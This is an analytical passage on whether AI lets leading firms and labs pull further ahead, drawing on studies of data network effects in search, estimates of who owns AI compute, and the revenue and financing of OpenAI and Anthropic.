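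Several of the seven sell AI, or the chips and computing power it runs on, so their growth may come from demand for AI rather than from using it well. It therefore doesn't show that AI helps only the largest firms. Imagine two companies that each have 100,000 employees and $50 billion in revenue. One sells chips and doubles its revenue because demand rises, while the other's revenue and both headcounts stay the same. Their combined revenue per employee rises from $500,000 to $750,000, even though neither has used AI to do anything better.

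Kedrosky (2026), in *Nine Charts on the AI Boom*, makes the same point about who is selling the technology, and adds that layoffs have also raised the figure. The choice of companies is another problem. Investors nicknamed the seven in 2023, after their shares had soared, so any chart that starts earlier follows companies chosen for their later success.

The flat line for the other 493 companies doesn't rule out large gains at the few that use AI heavily. Yu and colleagues found that 11% of S&P 500 companies had built AI deeply into their business by 2025, and that two-thirds of these were technology companies. That leaves about 18 companies outside technology. If AI had raised revenue per employee by 20% at all of them, the average across the 493 would be less than 1% higher.

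*Are the AI Boom's Benefits a Big Tech Monopoly?* (Duprey, 2026) reports an earlier Apollo comparison in which revenue per employee had risen by 20% since 2023 at the seven, to $270,000, and fallen by 14% at companies in the Russell 2000, an index of smaller firms. The comparison may leave out the small firms that did best with AI, because the index drops companies that grow too large for it.

A better test would select companies by their size in, say, 2021, compare each with rivals in its own industry, and exclude revenue from selling AI. Amazon reports its cloud business separately, so an analyst can do part of this by comparing the margins of its shopping business with those of other retailers. Yu and colleagues come closer to this test than Apollo does because they compare companies by how deeply they use AI. They find no difference in productivity, but the deep users could still be taking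 customers from rivals, as the companies in Babina's study did without becoming more productive.

### New firms and rented tools

AI could also weaken large firms by making it easier to start a small one. The OECD (2025) describes how AI may substitute for labour and reduce the minimum size at which a firm can compete. A founder who uses AI for programming, bookkeeping and customer service can put off hiring people to do that work.

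So far, statistics on new firms are weak evidence on whether AI helps the largest firms. Americans filed about 5.5 million applications to start a business in 2023, up from about 3.5 million in 2019, according to the Census Bureau. But most of that increase came in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and most applicants never hire anyone. A better test would be to compare industries with more and less exposure to generative AI. Lu and colleagues made this comparison for older AI in China and found no effect on entry.

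Start-ups built around AI attract a lot of venture capital, but *Competition in the age of AI* notes that large incumbents frequently buy them. A start-up that is bought still counts as a new firm in that year's entry figures, even though the incumbent now has its customers. High entry rates are therefore reassuring only if the new firms are still independent several years later.

Small firms can rent the same models as large ones, usually at similar prices, but Chatterji and colleagues warn that larger companies may be better placed to fit the models into their work. Suppose an AI subscription costs $360 per employee a year at any company, and connecting it to a company's records costs $2 million. The connection then costs $20 per employee at a company of 100,000 people and $10,000 per employee at a company of 200. If AI agents become able to do most of the connection work, the small company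 could save far more per employee.

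## Testing whether user data makes a product better and wins it more users

The questions, corrections and abandoned drafts of firms that rent an AI tool show its maker where the product works and where it fails. If the maker uses these records to improve the product, the improvements can attract more users, who generate more records. Investors and managers often call this loop a data network effect.

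The loop works only if more users generate more usable data, the data improves the product, and the improvement wins new users. A researcher has to measure all three links, because one very weak link can stop the loop. The table uses made-up strengths for the links, expressed as elasticities.

| Service | Users to data | Data to quality | Quality to users | Loop gain | What a 10% lead in users becomes |
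|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, with little data | 1 | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 | It keeps growing |
| Mature, with plenty of data | 1 | 0.03 | 4 | 0.12 | 11.4% |
| Mature, and users hardly notice quality | 1 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.015 | 10.2% |

In the second row, 10% more users generate 10% more data, which makes the product 0.3% better and attracts 1.2% more users. For this loop to reach a gain of 1, a 1% better product would have to attract 33% more users. When a company announces how many people use its product, it is describing the first link, from users to data. That link is usually strong and rarely determines whether the gain reaches 1.

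### Learning from everyone and learning about one person

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model an established firm and an entrant that compete on price for the same customers, period after period. In the simplest version, a product's value to a customer is:

**value = basic value + f(number of past periods in which the firm won the customers)**

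The function f is the firm's learning curve. It rises up to a limit, and the two firms can have different curves.

Some firms learn across users. Google Maps, for example, uses every driver's speed to predict traffic for all drivers. In the model, the firm that wins one period has a better product in the next and wins every later period too. Its advantage grows until the firm can learn no more, then stays the same size.

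Other products use each user's data to improve only for that user. A smart thermostat that learns one household's habits gets no better for the neighbours, but the longer the household has used it, the more they lose by replacing it. Hagiu and Wright find that the same firm wins whether learning is across users or within them, though it earns less when learning is within users. Each customer knows that a strong rival would be useful later, so the leader has to offer a lower price to keep customers.

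When a product combines the two kinds of learning, a new customer who will find it hard to leave wants the product that will improve most, which is the one other people will choose. The firm everyone expects to win may then win for that reason alone, even if its rival would have served them better. Hagiu and Wright think Google probably benefits from this in search, although users can switch to Microsoft's Bing for free.

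An entrant with no data can still win if its product will eventually be better than the incumbent's once it has data. Suppose the incumbent's product is worth $15 a period to each customer and can't improve further. The entrant's product is worth $10 now, $14 after one period of serving customers and $18 after two. Unless expectations tip the market as just described, the firm that creates more value over time wins in this model. If a dollar next period is worth 90 cents today, the incumbent's total value is $150 and the entrant's is about $168, so the entrant takes the market by selling cheaply at first. If a dollar next period is worth only 50 cents, the totals are $30 and $26, and the incumbent keeps its customers. A data lead therefore protects a firm better when its rivals can't find patient investors.

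### Returns that rise early and fall later

Farboodi and Veldkamp (2021), in *A Growth Model of the Data Economy*, treat data as a by-product of sales that helps a firm predict what its customers want. A young firm predicts badly, so it sells little and collects little data. Each improvement brings in more customers and more data, so returns can rise at first. They fall later because prediction error can't drop below zero. If each observation carries as much information as the firm started with, the first one halves the firm's uncertainty, measured as a variance, while the hundredth removes only about 0.01% of the original amount. The gain of a data loop can therefore be above 1 when a firm is starting out and fall far below 1 once it is very large.

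Amazon's sales forecasts give a fairly direct measurement of the second link. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2019) uses the company's private records to measure how forecast errors change with the number of products it sells and with how long each has been on sale. Statistical theory predicts that errors shrink with the square root of each quantity. Amazon's forecasts improved as products' histories grew longer, but having more products made almost no difference.

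This matters for compounding because a small retailer can't sell as many products as a giant one, but any retailer gets a longer history by waiting. Suppose errors shrink with the square root of the length of the history, and a leader has four years of data on a product while a follower has one. The follower's errors are twice as large. Ten years later, the leader has fourteen years of data and the follower has eleven, so the gap is still three years, but the follower's errors are only 13% larger.

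### What search engines learn from clicks

Search engines are the best place to test the loop, because each click shows which result a person wanted. The usual measure of quality is the click-through rate, the share of searches in which the user clicks a result, often the top one.

He, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Scale Effects in Web Search*, examined logs of hundreds of billions of searches on two large search engines. Click-through rates were something like 20% higher for common queries than for rare ones. But common queries may just be easier, since anyone who types "facebook" wants the same page. So the researchers followed thousands of queries that had been rare and then became moderately popular. Over the first thousand clicks, the click-through rate on these queries rose by only about 2%, with the fastest gains at the start. Most of the difference between common and rare queries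 was therefore probably a selection effect.

A gain of 2% can still matter. He et al. give the example of a new search engine that has a click-through rate of 60% with no history, compared with about 70% for established ones. Two or three points would be 20% to 30% of that gap.

Much of the remaining dispute concerns rare queries. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich, ran at the researchers' request in April 2020. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and produced results for 5,000 queries using twelve amounts of its user data, from 0.1% to 100%. Nearly 600 people then rated results for about 500 of the queries without knowing which search engine they came from.

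For popular queries, Cliqz's results were roughly as good as Google's and stopped improving once it used about 20% of its data. For rare queries, they were much worse than Google's and were still improving when Cliqz used all of its data. These rare queries, which people in the sample entered about once a week, made up 74% of traffic. Cliqz announced soon afterwards that it was closing.

The experiment is convincing evidence that data improves quality, because nothing else changed. It is less informative about large competitors, because a bigger search engine receives the same question more often, so fewer of its queries are rare. On Bing, queries that people entered fewer than 100 times in a year made up about 39% of searches. He and colleagues also found that search engines can group differently worded queries that seek the same thing, which cut the number of distinct requests among a billion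 rare queries roughly tenfold. More data improves this grouping too, so grouping gives large search engines a further advantage while easing the data shortage for everyone.

Followers can also use some of the leader's data. Klein and colleagues describe an experiment by Lei, Chen and Sen at a small Chinese search engine that had been using the market leader's data to suggest search terms. When the researchers removed access to that data, clicks on the suggestions fell by 4.6%.

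Personal history also helps. *Search Personalization* (2019) re-ranked a leading search engine's results using each person's past searches and clicks, which raised clicks on the top result by 3.5%. History from earlier sessions helped more than history from the current one. Using Yahoo data, Schäfer and Sapi (2023) found in *Complementarities in learning from data* that longer histories for each user also make learning across users more efficient. Studies that measure the two kinds of learning separately may therefore understate the advantage of a search engine that has both.

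Even a search engine's owner can't measure this learning with an ordinary experiment. If half the users see a new ranking and half see the old one, clicks from both halves feed the same system, and both benefit. *Measuring Service Level Learning Effects in Search via Query Randomized Experiments*, published by Amazon, avoids this problem by randomly assigning queries, rather than users, to the two versions.

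### Paying people to leave Google

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, come closest to measuring the whole loop. They recruited 2,354 Americans who search on desktop computers, nearly all of them Google users, and tracked their searches through a browser extension. One group had to choose a search engine. Another was offered money, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks and then had to choose.

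When Google users only had to choose a search engine, 1.2% picked Bing. Among those offered $10 to switch, 58% did, and a third of the switchers stayed with Bing after the payment ended, or about 19% of everyone offered the money. Most of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected.

To test whether better search results attract users, the researchers used the extension to secretly reverse the order of Bing's results for some of the people who had switched. These people noticed and rated Bing lower. Bing's share of their searches fell by about 3 percentage points, but the estimate is imprecise and consistent with anything from no effect to a fall of 9 points.

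To estimate how data affects quality, Allcott and colleagues used Bing's logs of 43,991 new search terms. They estimated that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. Google has about eight times Bing's share of American desktop searches, so the elasticity is just under 0.03, about the same as in the mature rows of the table.

Combining these results, they calculated that feedback through data adds only about 1% to any change in market share, a loop gain of about 0.01. Forcing Google to share its data would leave its market share at 88.9%. Removing every other obstacle, including inattention and wrong beliefs about Bing, would cut it to about 76%, and also sharing the data would lower it by less than half a percentage point more.

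Google's large lead in search therefore looks more persistent than compounding. Google spends $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on browsers and phones, and people who never try Bing don't find out that they might like it. In the gap equation, these payments belong in b, the outside push.

A loop gain of 0.01 is probably too low, but even several times that figure would be far below 1. The data estimate comes only from new queries, and the experiment lasted about two months, while a search engine's reputation may take years to change. Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work speculative. Microsoft, which owns Bing, supplied the logs, but the finding goes against its commercial interest because it would receive Google's data under a sharing rule.

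More seriously, an experiment that compares two existing products would miss how user data affects investment. Klein and colleagues describe a model by Prüfer and Schottmüller in which user data makes it cheaper to improve a product. A small firm that invests in a better search engine can expect the leader to copy it quickly and at lower cost, so investors don't fund the small firm, and the leader then has less need to innovate.

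### Data that leaks to other firms

Many companies pool their data without signing a deal with one another. Bian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Data as a Networked Asset*, studied 1,031 listed American firms that own mobile apps. Apps often contain analytics software from an outside supplier. The supplier combines records on the same person from many apps and sends each firm a better picture of its customers. Bian and colleagues counted two firms as connected if their apps contained the same software.

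Connected firms' results rose and fell together, even after accounting for similarities in their products. The pattern weakened when Apple restricted tracking across apps, which suggests that shared data was causing it. When hackers attacked a firm, the firms connected to it also did worse than others.

As with AI labs that learn from each other, shared data can speed up everyone's growth without widening the gap between firms. In a model fitted to these firms, Bian and colleagues estimate that before Apple's change, removing Meta would have lowered the whole group's value by 2.5 times Meta's own. After the change, the figure was 1.2 times. But many connected firms aren't competitors, and two firms can rise and fall together while one stays far ahead, so the study measures how data spreads, not how the gap changes.

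### What a chatbot learns from its users

Language model developers began with text that anyone could collect from the web, and many now buy more. Radsch (2026) reports in *Layered Data, Layered Power* that Reddit, a discussion site, made deals worth $60 million with both OpenAI and Google. A supplier that sells to both companies gives neither a lead over the other. Developers can also train on answers from a rival's model or on synthetic data generated with AI, though training on a model's own output can make later models worse.

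User data is a better record than any of these sources of what people ask for today and where the current model fails, but it can be hard to interpret. A click on a search result is fairly clear, whereas someone who stops replying to a chatbot may have found the answer or given up.

Coding tools give clearer signals, because a program runs or crashes and a developer keeps the change or deletes it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), expects this to favour labs that keep their models closed and sell access to them. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Labs whose tools developers use at work get a steady supply of real tasks and could train directly on the feedback. Lambert calls this the first clear technical area in which closed labs could dominate open-weight ones.

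This is a forecast, and Lambert offers no measurement of how much user feedback improves a model. Lambert also writes that, surprisingly, the best closed models did not pull further ahead of open ones between the second half of 2025 and mid-2026. But that comparison relies heavily on benchmarks, and Lambert thinks closed models are better in ways that benchmarks miss, particularly for people who keep setting them new problems. Those are cases where learning from users would plausibly help.

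A lab could settle much of this by repeating the Cliqz experiment. It would train three copies of a model from the same starting point on 1%, 20% and 100% of the lab's user feedback, and a fourth on feedback from paid contractors. Developers would use the copies without knowing which was which. If the copy with 20% did as well as the one with everything, a rival with a fifth of the users would be at little disadvantage. If the contractors' feedback worked as well as the users', a rival with no users could enter the market by paying contractors for feedback.

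Researchers also need to check whether gaining users gives a lab more data. Radsch reports that technology companies often reserve the right to train on whatever people create with their products, especially on free plans. If paying businesses keep their records out of training, a lab could gain many valuable customers but little data from them.

### Memory keeps customers without improving the model

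An assistant that remembers a person's projects, colleagues and preferences is more useful to that person after a year than on the first day. Switching to a rival is worthwhile only if the rival is better by at least the value of that memory. Hagiu and Wright call this within-user learning. It doesn't make the product better for a new customer, because the assistant has no memory of them yet.

Memory can make a lead last much longer, but memory alone can't make it compound. Suppose one assistant has 60% of users and another has 40%. Each year, a tenth of each assistant's users reconsider and split evenly between the two. The leader's share falls to 59% after a year, so ρ is about 0.9. If memory halves the number who reconsider, the share falls to 59.5% and ρ is about 0.95. If nobody reconsiders, ρ is 1. For ρ to exceed 1, the leader must also use its size to win more than its current share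 of the people who are choosing.

People also stay with a product out of habit, so a high rate of staying doesn't prove that memory matters. In the search experiment, Allcott and colleagues paid some Google users to change their default to Bing for two days. Two months later, 46% of those who accepted were still using Bing. About as many of them said they had forgotten or couldn't be bothered to switch back as said they preferred it. Yet the estimated cost of switching was less than a cent. An assistant's maker could separate the effects of memory and habit by letting a random group of customers export the assistant's memories of them to a rival. If these customers leave no more often than everyone else, habit is the main reason people stay.

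### Is data a barrier to entry?

Radsch, of the Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies, argues that competition authorities underestimate the importance of data because they look at one market at a time. Google has more than 500 million users on each of 15 services, and what it learns from one can improve another at little extra cost. It trains its own models on YouTube videos while telling other companies that doing so breaks YouTube's rules. In Radsch's view, power comes from controlling who can collect data in future, and a rival can't overcome that control by licensing an old archive.

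Radsch's paper explains well how the first link could favour a few companies, but it is a framework for analysis and doesn't estimate how much the additional data improves a model. The search studies suggest the improvement could be small once a company has plenty of data of the same kind. They provide less evidence about combining different kinds of data, which is Radsch's main worry.

Manne and Auer take the opposite view in *From Data Myths to Data Reality* (2024), citing OpenAI. When ChatGPT appeared, Google and Meta had far more user data, and Meta probably had the world's largest collection of real chats, yet a little-known company overtook both. Google had once overtaken Yahoo from a similar position. These cases are strong evidence against the idea that a large stock of data from one product guarantees success in the next, but they don't test whether ChatGPT's conversations now help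 it stay ahead.

In *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026), published by the free-market Mercatus Center, Abbott and Marar argue that developers can buy, license, collect or generate the data they need, and that having the right data matters more than having the most. By November 2024, seventeen labs had models that beat GPT-4, the OpenAI model that had been far ahead of most rivals in September 2023. This shows a lag of some months behind GPT-4, but not how far the seventeen labs still trailed OpenAI, which had newer models by then.

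Market shares are a better check on the whole loop from user data to a better product to more users. Manne and Auer put ChatGPT's share of chatbot use at about 60% in early 2024, and Abbott and Marar put it at 61.3% in December 2025. Estimates from different sources are only roughly comparable, and a share this high has limited room to rise. Still, a strong data network effect should have drawn new users towards ChatGPT as its stock of conversations grew enormously over those two years, but its share barely changed. If anything, Google's Gemini was gaining slightly at the end of the period.

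The two sides disagree most about whether to force leading firms to share data. European law already gives rival search engines the right to ask Google for search data. Klein and colleagues think that sharing is necessary for competition but probably not enough, while Abbott and Marar think such rules would discourage companies from building the services that produce the data. Hagiu and Wright find some support for both views. Helping the losing firm learn usually benefits customers, but firms that expect to have to share data have less reason to offer low prices to win customers.

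Voluntary data sharing can also harm customers. *The Strategic Value of Data Sharing in Interdependent Markets* models a technology giant entering the market of a specialist, such as a smartwatch maker. The specialist may gain by giving the giant its data for free, because the giant then profits from the specialist's sales and competes less aggressively against it. Both firms earn more, but their customers can face higher prices and less innovation.

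## Measuring who controls computing power and whether revenue buys a growing share

A lab can also try to pull ahead by spending its revenue on compute that its rivals can't afford. To test whether this works, researchers need to know how much compute each lab has and who paid for it. Companies rarely publish either, so most of the evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates both from company accounts, chip sales and data centres.

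Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The series stops there because Epoch had not finalised its figures for the first quarter of 2026.

### How Epoch counts the chips

Epoch AI first calculates how many chips of each type the chip makers sold by dividing their revenue from that type by its price. It then converts these counts to H100-equivalents, in which Nvidia's H100 chip counts as 1. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives the example of a Google chip that counts as 2.3 because it can perform 2.3 times as many basic operations per second as an H100.

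It is harder to work out who bought the chips. Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, tells investors that its few largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each one buys. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides that half using financial analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. For example, analysts put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's fast-growing capital spending. That seemed unlikely in an AI boom, so Epoch raised the share to about 13%.

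Some estimates are much firmer, such as Epoch's for CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. CoreWeave publishes the electrical capacity of its data centres, from which Epoch calculates that it was running about 781,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At typical rental prices, its fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion that year, and CoreWeave reported revenue of $5.1 billion. The five largest owners publish nothing that allows such a close check.

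The rise from 63% to 71% is uncertain. An earlier version of Epoch AI's estimate put the five companies' share at the start of 2024 at about 60%, not 63%. Epoch also counts every chip Google designs as belonging to Google. That was reasonable until 2025, but Broadcom, which helps make the chips, planned to start selling them to outside customers such as Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, so counting all of them as Google's would now overstate concentration.

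The unit of measurement matters too. Epoch estimates that the world's compute grew 2.6-fold in a year when measured in basic operations, but 4.6-fold when measured by its capacity to run AI agents. Companies with the newest chips would probably have a larger share on the second measure.

Even if the figures are right, they aren't evidence of runaway growth in the five companies' share. If the world's stock of chips tripled every year over the period, as it did in 2025, the companies would have needed to buy about 72% of all new chips to go from 63% of the stock to 71%. If they kept buying 72%, their share would level off there, barely above 71%. Nvidia said that its other customers grew faster than the top five in the quarter to January 2026.

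### Owning chips and using them

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), whereas OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. But Google devotes about half of its capacity to its cloud business and uses some of the rest to select adverts and videos. Its frontier lab, Google DeepMind, may well have had less compute than OpenAI.

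Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five labs were using in December 2025, regardless of who owned the chips. The last column gives each estimate as a share of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch thinks were running at the time.

| Lab | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
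| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five labs used about 38%. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) had put OpenAI's share at 10% to 15% and the five labs' combined share at probably less than half. The remaining compute has uses such as running other companies' models, recommendation systems and scientific software.

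These shares depend on how long chips take to install. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the estimate that 16 million were running assumes a three-month wait between sale and use. A six-month wait would lower that estimate to about 12 million and raise the five labs' share to about 51%.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows a rough test of whether OpenAI was pulling away from Anthropic in computing power. The figure for OpenAI is the most reliable for a large lab, because the company disclosed its power capacity and a separate calculation from its cloud bill nearly matches it. Anthropic's figure is less certain because it relies on an estimate by OpenAI in a memo to investors. OpenAI had about 1.85 times Anthropic's compute at the end of 2024 and 1.46 times a year later, so the log gap shrank from 0.61 to 0.38. Reported spending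 shows a smaller change in the same direction, with Anthropic's cloud bill rising from 37% of OpenAI's to 42%.

### When a lab can rent what it doesn't own

Five companies can own most of the chips while hundreds of others use them, because idle chips earn nothing and cloud companies compete for customers. OpenAI and Anthropic became two of the world's largest users of compute by renting it.

Renting works less well in a shortage. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, April 2026) reported that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, even at record spending. Epoch found that the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in the first months of the year. At that price, a company that rents by the hour gets about 23% less compute for the same money, while one with a long contract at the old price loses nothing. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts. If other companies have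 already reserved the capacity, a newcomer may be unable to get it at any reasonable price.

A lab can also lose access to chips when its supplier is a competitor. Google rents chips to Anthropic and runs its own frontier lab, DeepMind, which can't use the chips Google rents out. Google has kept renting so far, but it might stop if it expected to earn more by giving the chips to DeepMind.

A deal in spring 2026 went the other way. xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than twice Anthropic's total compute bill for 2025. Anthropic had more demand than its compute could serve, and the deal gave it the use of chips from a lab that was behind it, without the wait for a new data centre. Revenue can evidently buy compute share very quickly. But the rent also gives xAI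 money for its planned expansion of Colossus 2, so the deal widens the compute gap now and could help xAI close it later.

### How fast a share can grow

A lab's share of the world's compute rises only if its compute grows faster than everyone's does:

**share after t years = starting share × (lab's yearly growth ÷ world's yearly growth)^t**

Epoch's illustration starts with Anthropic and OpenAI holding a combined 20% of the world's compute. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third each year, doubling in about 2.4 years and reaching 84% after five. The table also shows what this would mean for everyone else, ignoring chips that wear out.

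| Year | Labs' share of all compute | Labs' share of the year's new compute | Yearly growth of everyone else's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 30% | 2.8× |
| 2 | 36% | 40% | 2.6× |
| 3 | 47% | 53% | 2.4× |
| 4 | 63% | 71% | 2.1× |
| 5 | 84% | 95% | 1.3× |
| 6 | 112% | 126% | Impossible |

In the sixth year the two labs would need more chips than the world produces. Their growth would have to slow well before then, since Meta won't give up the chips it uses to choose adverts unless someone pays it more than those adverts earn.

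Alternatively, the world could build compute faster. If everyone else's compute kept growing 2.75-fold a year while the labs' quadrupled annually, the labs would have 62% of the world's compute after five years instead of 84%, and the world would have about 36% more compute than in the first case. Epoch AI thinks that once the labs use most of the world's compute, quadrupling their compute every year would require total capital spending to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch's *The finances of AI* reports that capital spending by the five largest compute owners was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

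If the labs' share of the world's compute levels off near 100%, the loop between revenue and compute can seem to be weakening when the labs have only run out of chips to buy. Dividing the labs' compute by everyone else's, instead of by the world total, gives a measure with no upper limit.

The steep rise in the table isn't compounding either, because the labs' compute grows by a third relative to the world's every year, whether they hold 20% of the total or 60%.

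In Epoch's newer figures, from November 2026, Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the world's compute has been growing 2.6-fold. How fast each lab's share of the world's compute grows depends heavily on prices, because the lab figures measure spending rather than compute. Here is how long each lab's share would take to double.

| | Compute gets 30% dearer each year | Prices don't change | Each dollar buys 30% more each year |
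|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.1 years | 1.6 years | 1.0 years |
| OpenAI | Never, because its share shrinks | 4.8 years | 1.7 years |

Some evidence supports both outer columns. Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which fits OpenAI's record in 2024 and 2025, when its power capacity tripled and its compute quadrupled each year. But rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026. An analyst who knows only what a lab spends can't tell whether its share of compute is doubling every couple of years or shrinking.

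With unchanged prices, the two labs' combined share of the world's compute would rise from 18% at the end of 2025 to 86% at the end of 2030, which is close to Epoch's original illustration. Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in spring 2027 and hold about three quarters of the two labs' compute by the end of 2030, which the combined share alone would not show.

### Revenue has already changed leaders

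*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gives enough figures to check the revenue step in the loop by which labs turn better models into more compute. The table uses annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. For the first two dates, OpenAI's figure is the two companies' combined total minus Anthropic's.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI's lead in logarithms |
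|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | $5.5 billion | $1 billion | 1.70 |
| Start of 2026 | $21 billion | $9 billion | 0.85 |
| Summer 2026 | $40 billion | $65 billion | −0.49 |

At the start of 2025 OpenAI had more than five times Anthropic's revenue, and it still had more compute at the end of that year. But the revenue gap halved in a year and then reversed, when it should have widened if OpenAI's advantages had compounded.

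Ordinary catch-up can close a gap but can't put the follower ahead, so something else must also have favoured Anthropic. You and Bye suggest that coding agents became good enough for many more jobs around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. The Decoder likewise attributes the change of leader largely to Anthropic's coding tools.

The date when the two companies' revenues crossed is uncertain because they count revenue differently. When a customer buys access through a cloud company, Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI books only its cut. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's figure at $50 billion. The earlier figure, about $70 billion, had counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. That is above Anthropic's total for July, though Anthropic had probably grown since. The gap between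 the companies narrowed too much during 2025 for accounting to explain it.

OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that it was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. Landymore (2026) adds in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that this was 20% below what the company had hoped. But two months is a short time, and revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters.

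If the new model is the reason, customers respond quickly to how a lab's latest release compares with its rivals'. That strong link from capability to revenue raises the loop gain, but it also means a lab can lose its advantage with one weak release, because customers care little about who was ahead last year.

The gap between these two labs and everyone else may follow a different pattern. The Decoder cites an analysis in which OpenAI and Anthropic took 89% of the revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups in mid-2026. But that figure covers only one point in time, so it can't show a trend, and it leaves out Google and Meta, the rivals best able to pay for compute.

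### Who pays for the chips

Until recently, Anthropic's revenue was too small to pay for its compute. In 2025 the company took in $4.5 billion and spent $6.8 billion on compute, so investors would have had to cover about a third of the compute bill even if Anthropic had had no other costs. By the third quarter of 2026 it was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute, but its July revenue was equivalent to about $16 billion a quarter. Although some of that revenue goes to cloud partners and staff, it could now cover the compute bill, which it has to do before the loop can run without outside money.

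OpenAI's revenue does not yet cover its costs. The company planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, as much as its annualised revenue even after the summer's growth, and Landymore reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter.

Lenders will also finance chips years before the revenue arrives. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion data centre programme. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind it. About $35 billion of the debt is for a company set up to buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The other $15 billion is for buildings. Broadcom has promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google supports the building loans in a similar way.

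The support makes borrowing cheaper. Most of the debt that Broadcom backs pays 5.75% interest, while the part without backing pays 8.5%, partly because those lenders also get repaid last. Broadcom and Google sell more chips if Anthropic grows, so they had a reason to help a lab that was then behind OpenAI. Suppliers with this incentive can help trailing labs keep competing.

Whether investors' money makes a lead compound depends on who gets it. Suppose one lab earns $60 billion and another $40 billion, and each spends half its revenue on compute. The leader then buys 1.5 times as much compute as the follower. If investors give each lab another $50 billion for compute, the leader buys only 1.14 times as much. If they give the $50 billion only to the leader, the leader buys four times as much.

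In late 2026 investors seemed to favour the revenue leader. Anthropic raised about $81 billion from a public share sale in November, while OpenAI was reportedly struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. If a lead in revenue reliably attracts capital on this scale, that capital is part of the feedback loop between revenue and computing power and makes it much stronger. But lenders arranged much of the debt behind Anthropic's data centres before revenue took off, so that money counts as coming from outside the loop.

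At the third-quarter rate of spending, $81 billion from a share sale would pay for two years of Anthropic's compute. If its spending keeps quadrupling, the money will last just under a year, and the company will then need either far more revenue or another round of investment.

Labs also commit to buying compute long before they use it. According to the headline of The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, Anthropic's recent deals add up to about thirteen times its current yearly spending. Such deals keep a lab's compute growing for some time after its revenue stalls. OpenAI's share could therefore rise through 2027 on contracts it signed when sales were growing quickly, and an analyst might mistake that rise for evidence that its advantage is still compounding.

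### What to look for in the next shares

The most useful test would rank the labs by revenue at the end of 2026 and follow the same labs for two or three years. If advantages compound, the leaders' compute should grow faster than their followers', the difference in growth rates should widen as the lead does, and revenue should pay for a rising share of the leaders' compute. If Anthropic's compute grows a third faster than OpenAI's every year, the lead is growing without compounding. If the difference goes from a third to a half and then to two thirds, the case for compounding is much stronger, provided the change isn't just due to investors putting in more each year. If compute is instead spreading to smaller labs, they should take a rising share of each year's new compute, which would show the change sooner than their share of the total stock.

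Lower chip prices don't by themselves show that computing power is spreading to more labs. If prices halve, every lab can buy twice as much with the same budget, and the ratio of the leader's computing power to a follower's doesn't change. Falling rental prices are stronger evidence when they reflect the end of a chip shortage, because followers who couldn't get chips at all can then rent them. Rising prices favour labs with long contracts and good credit, which are usually the larger ones.

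Used chips could also help followers if leaders replace older machines and others can rent or buy them cheaply. There was little sign of this in 2026. CoreWeave still had strong demand for older generations of chips, and the best-known transfer of existing chips was from xAI to Anthropic, one of the largest users of chips.

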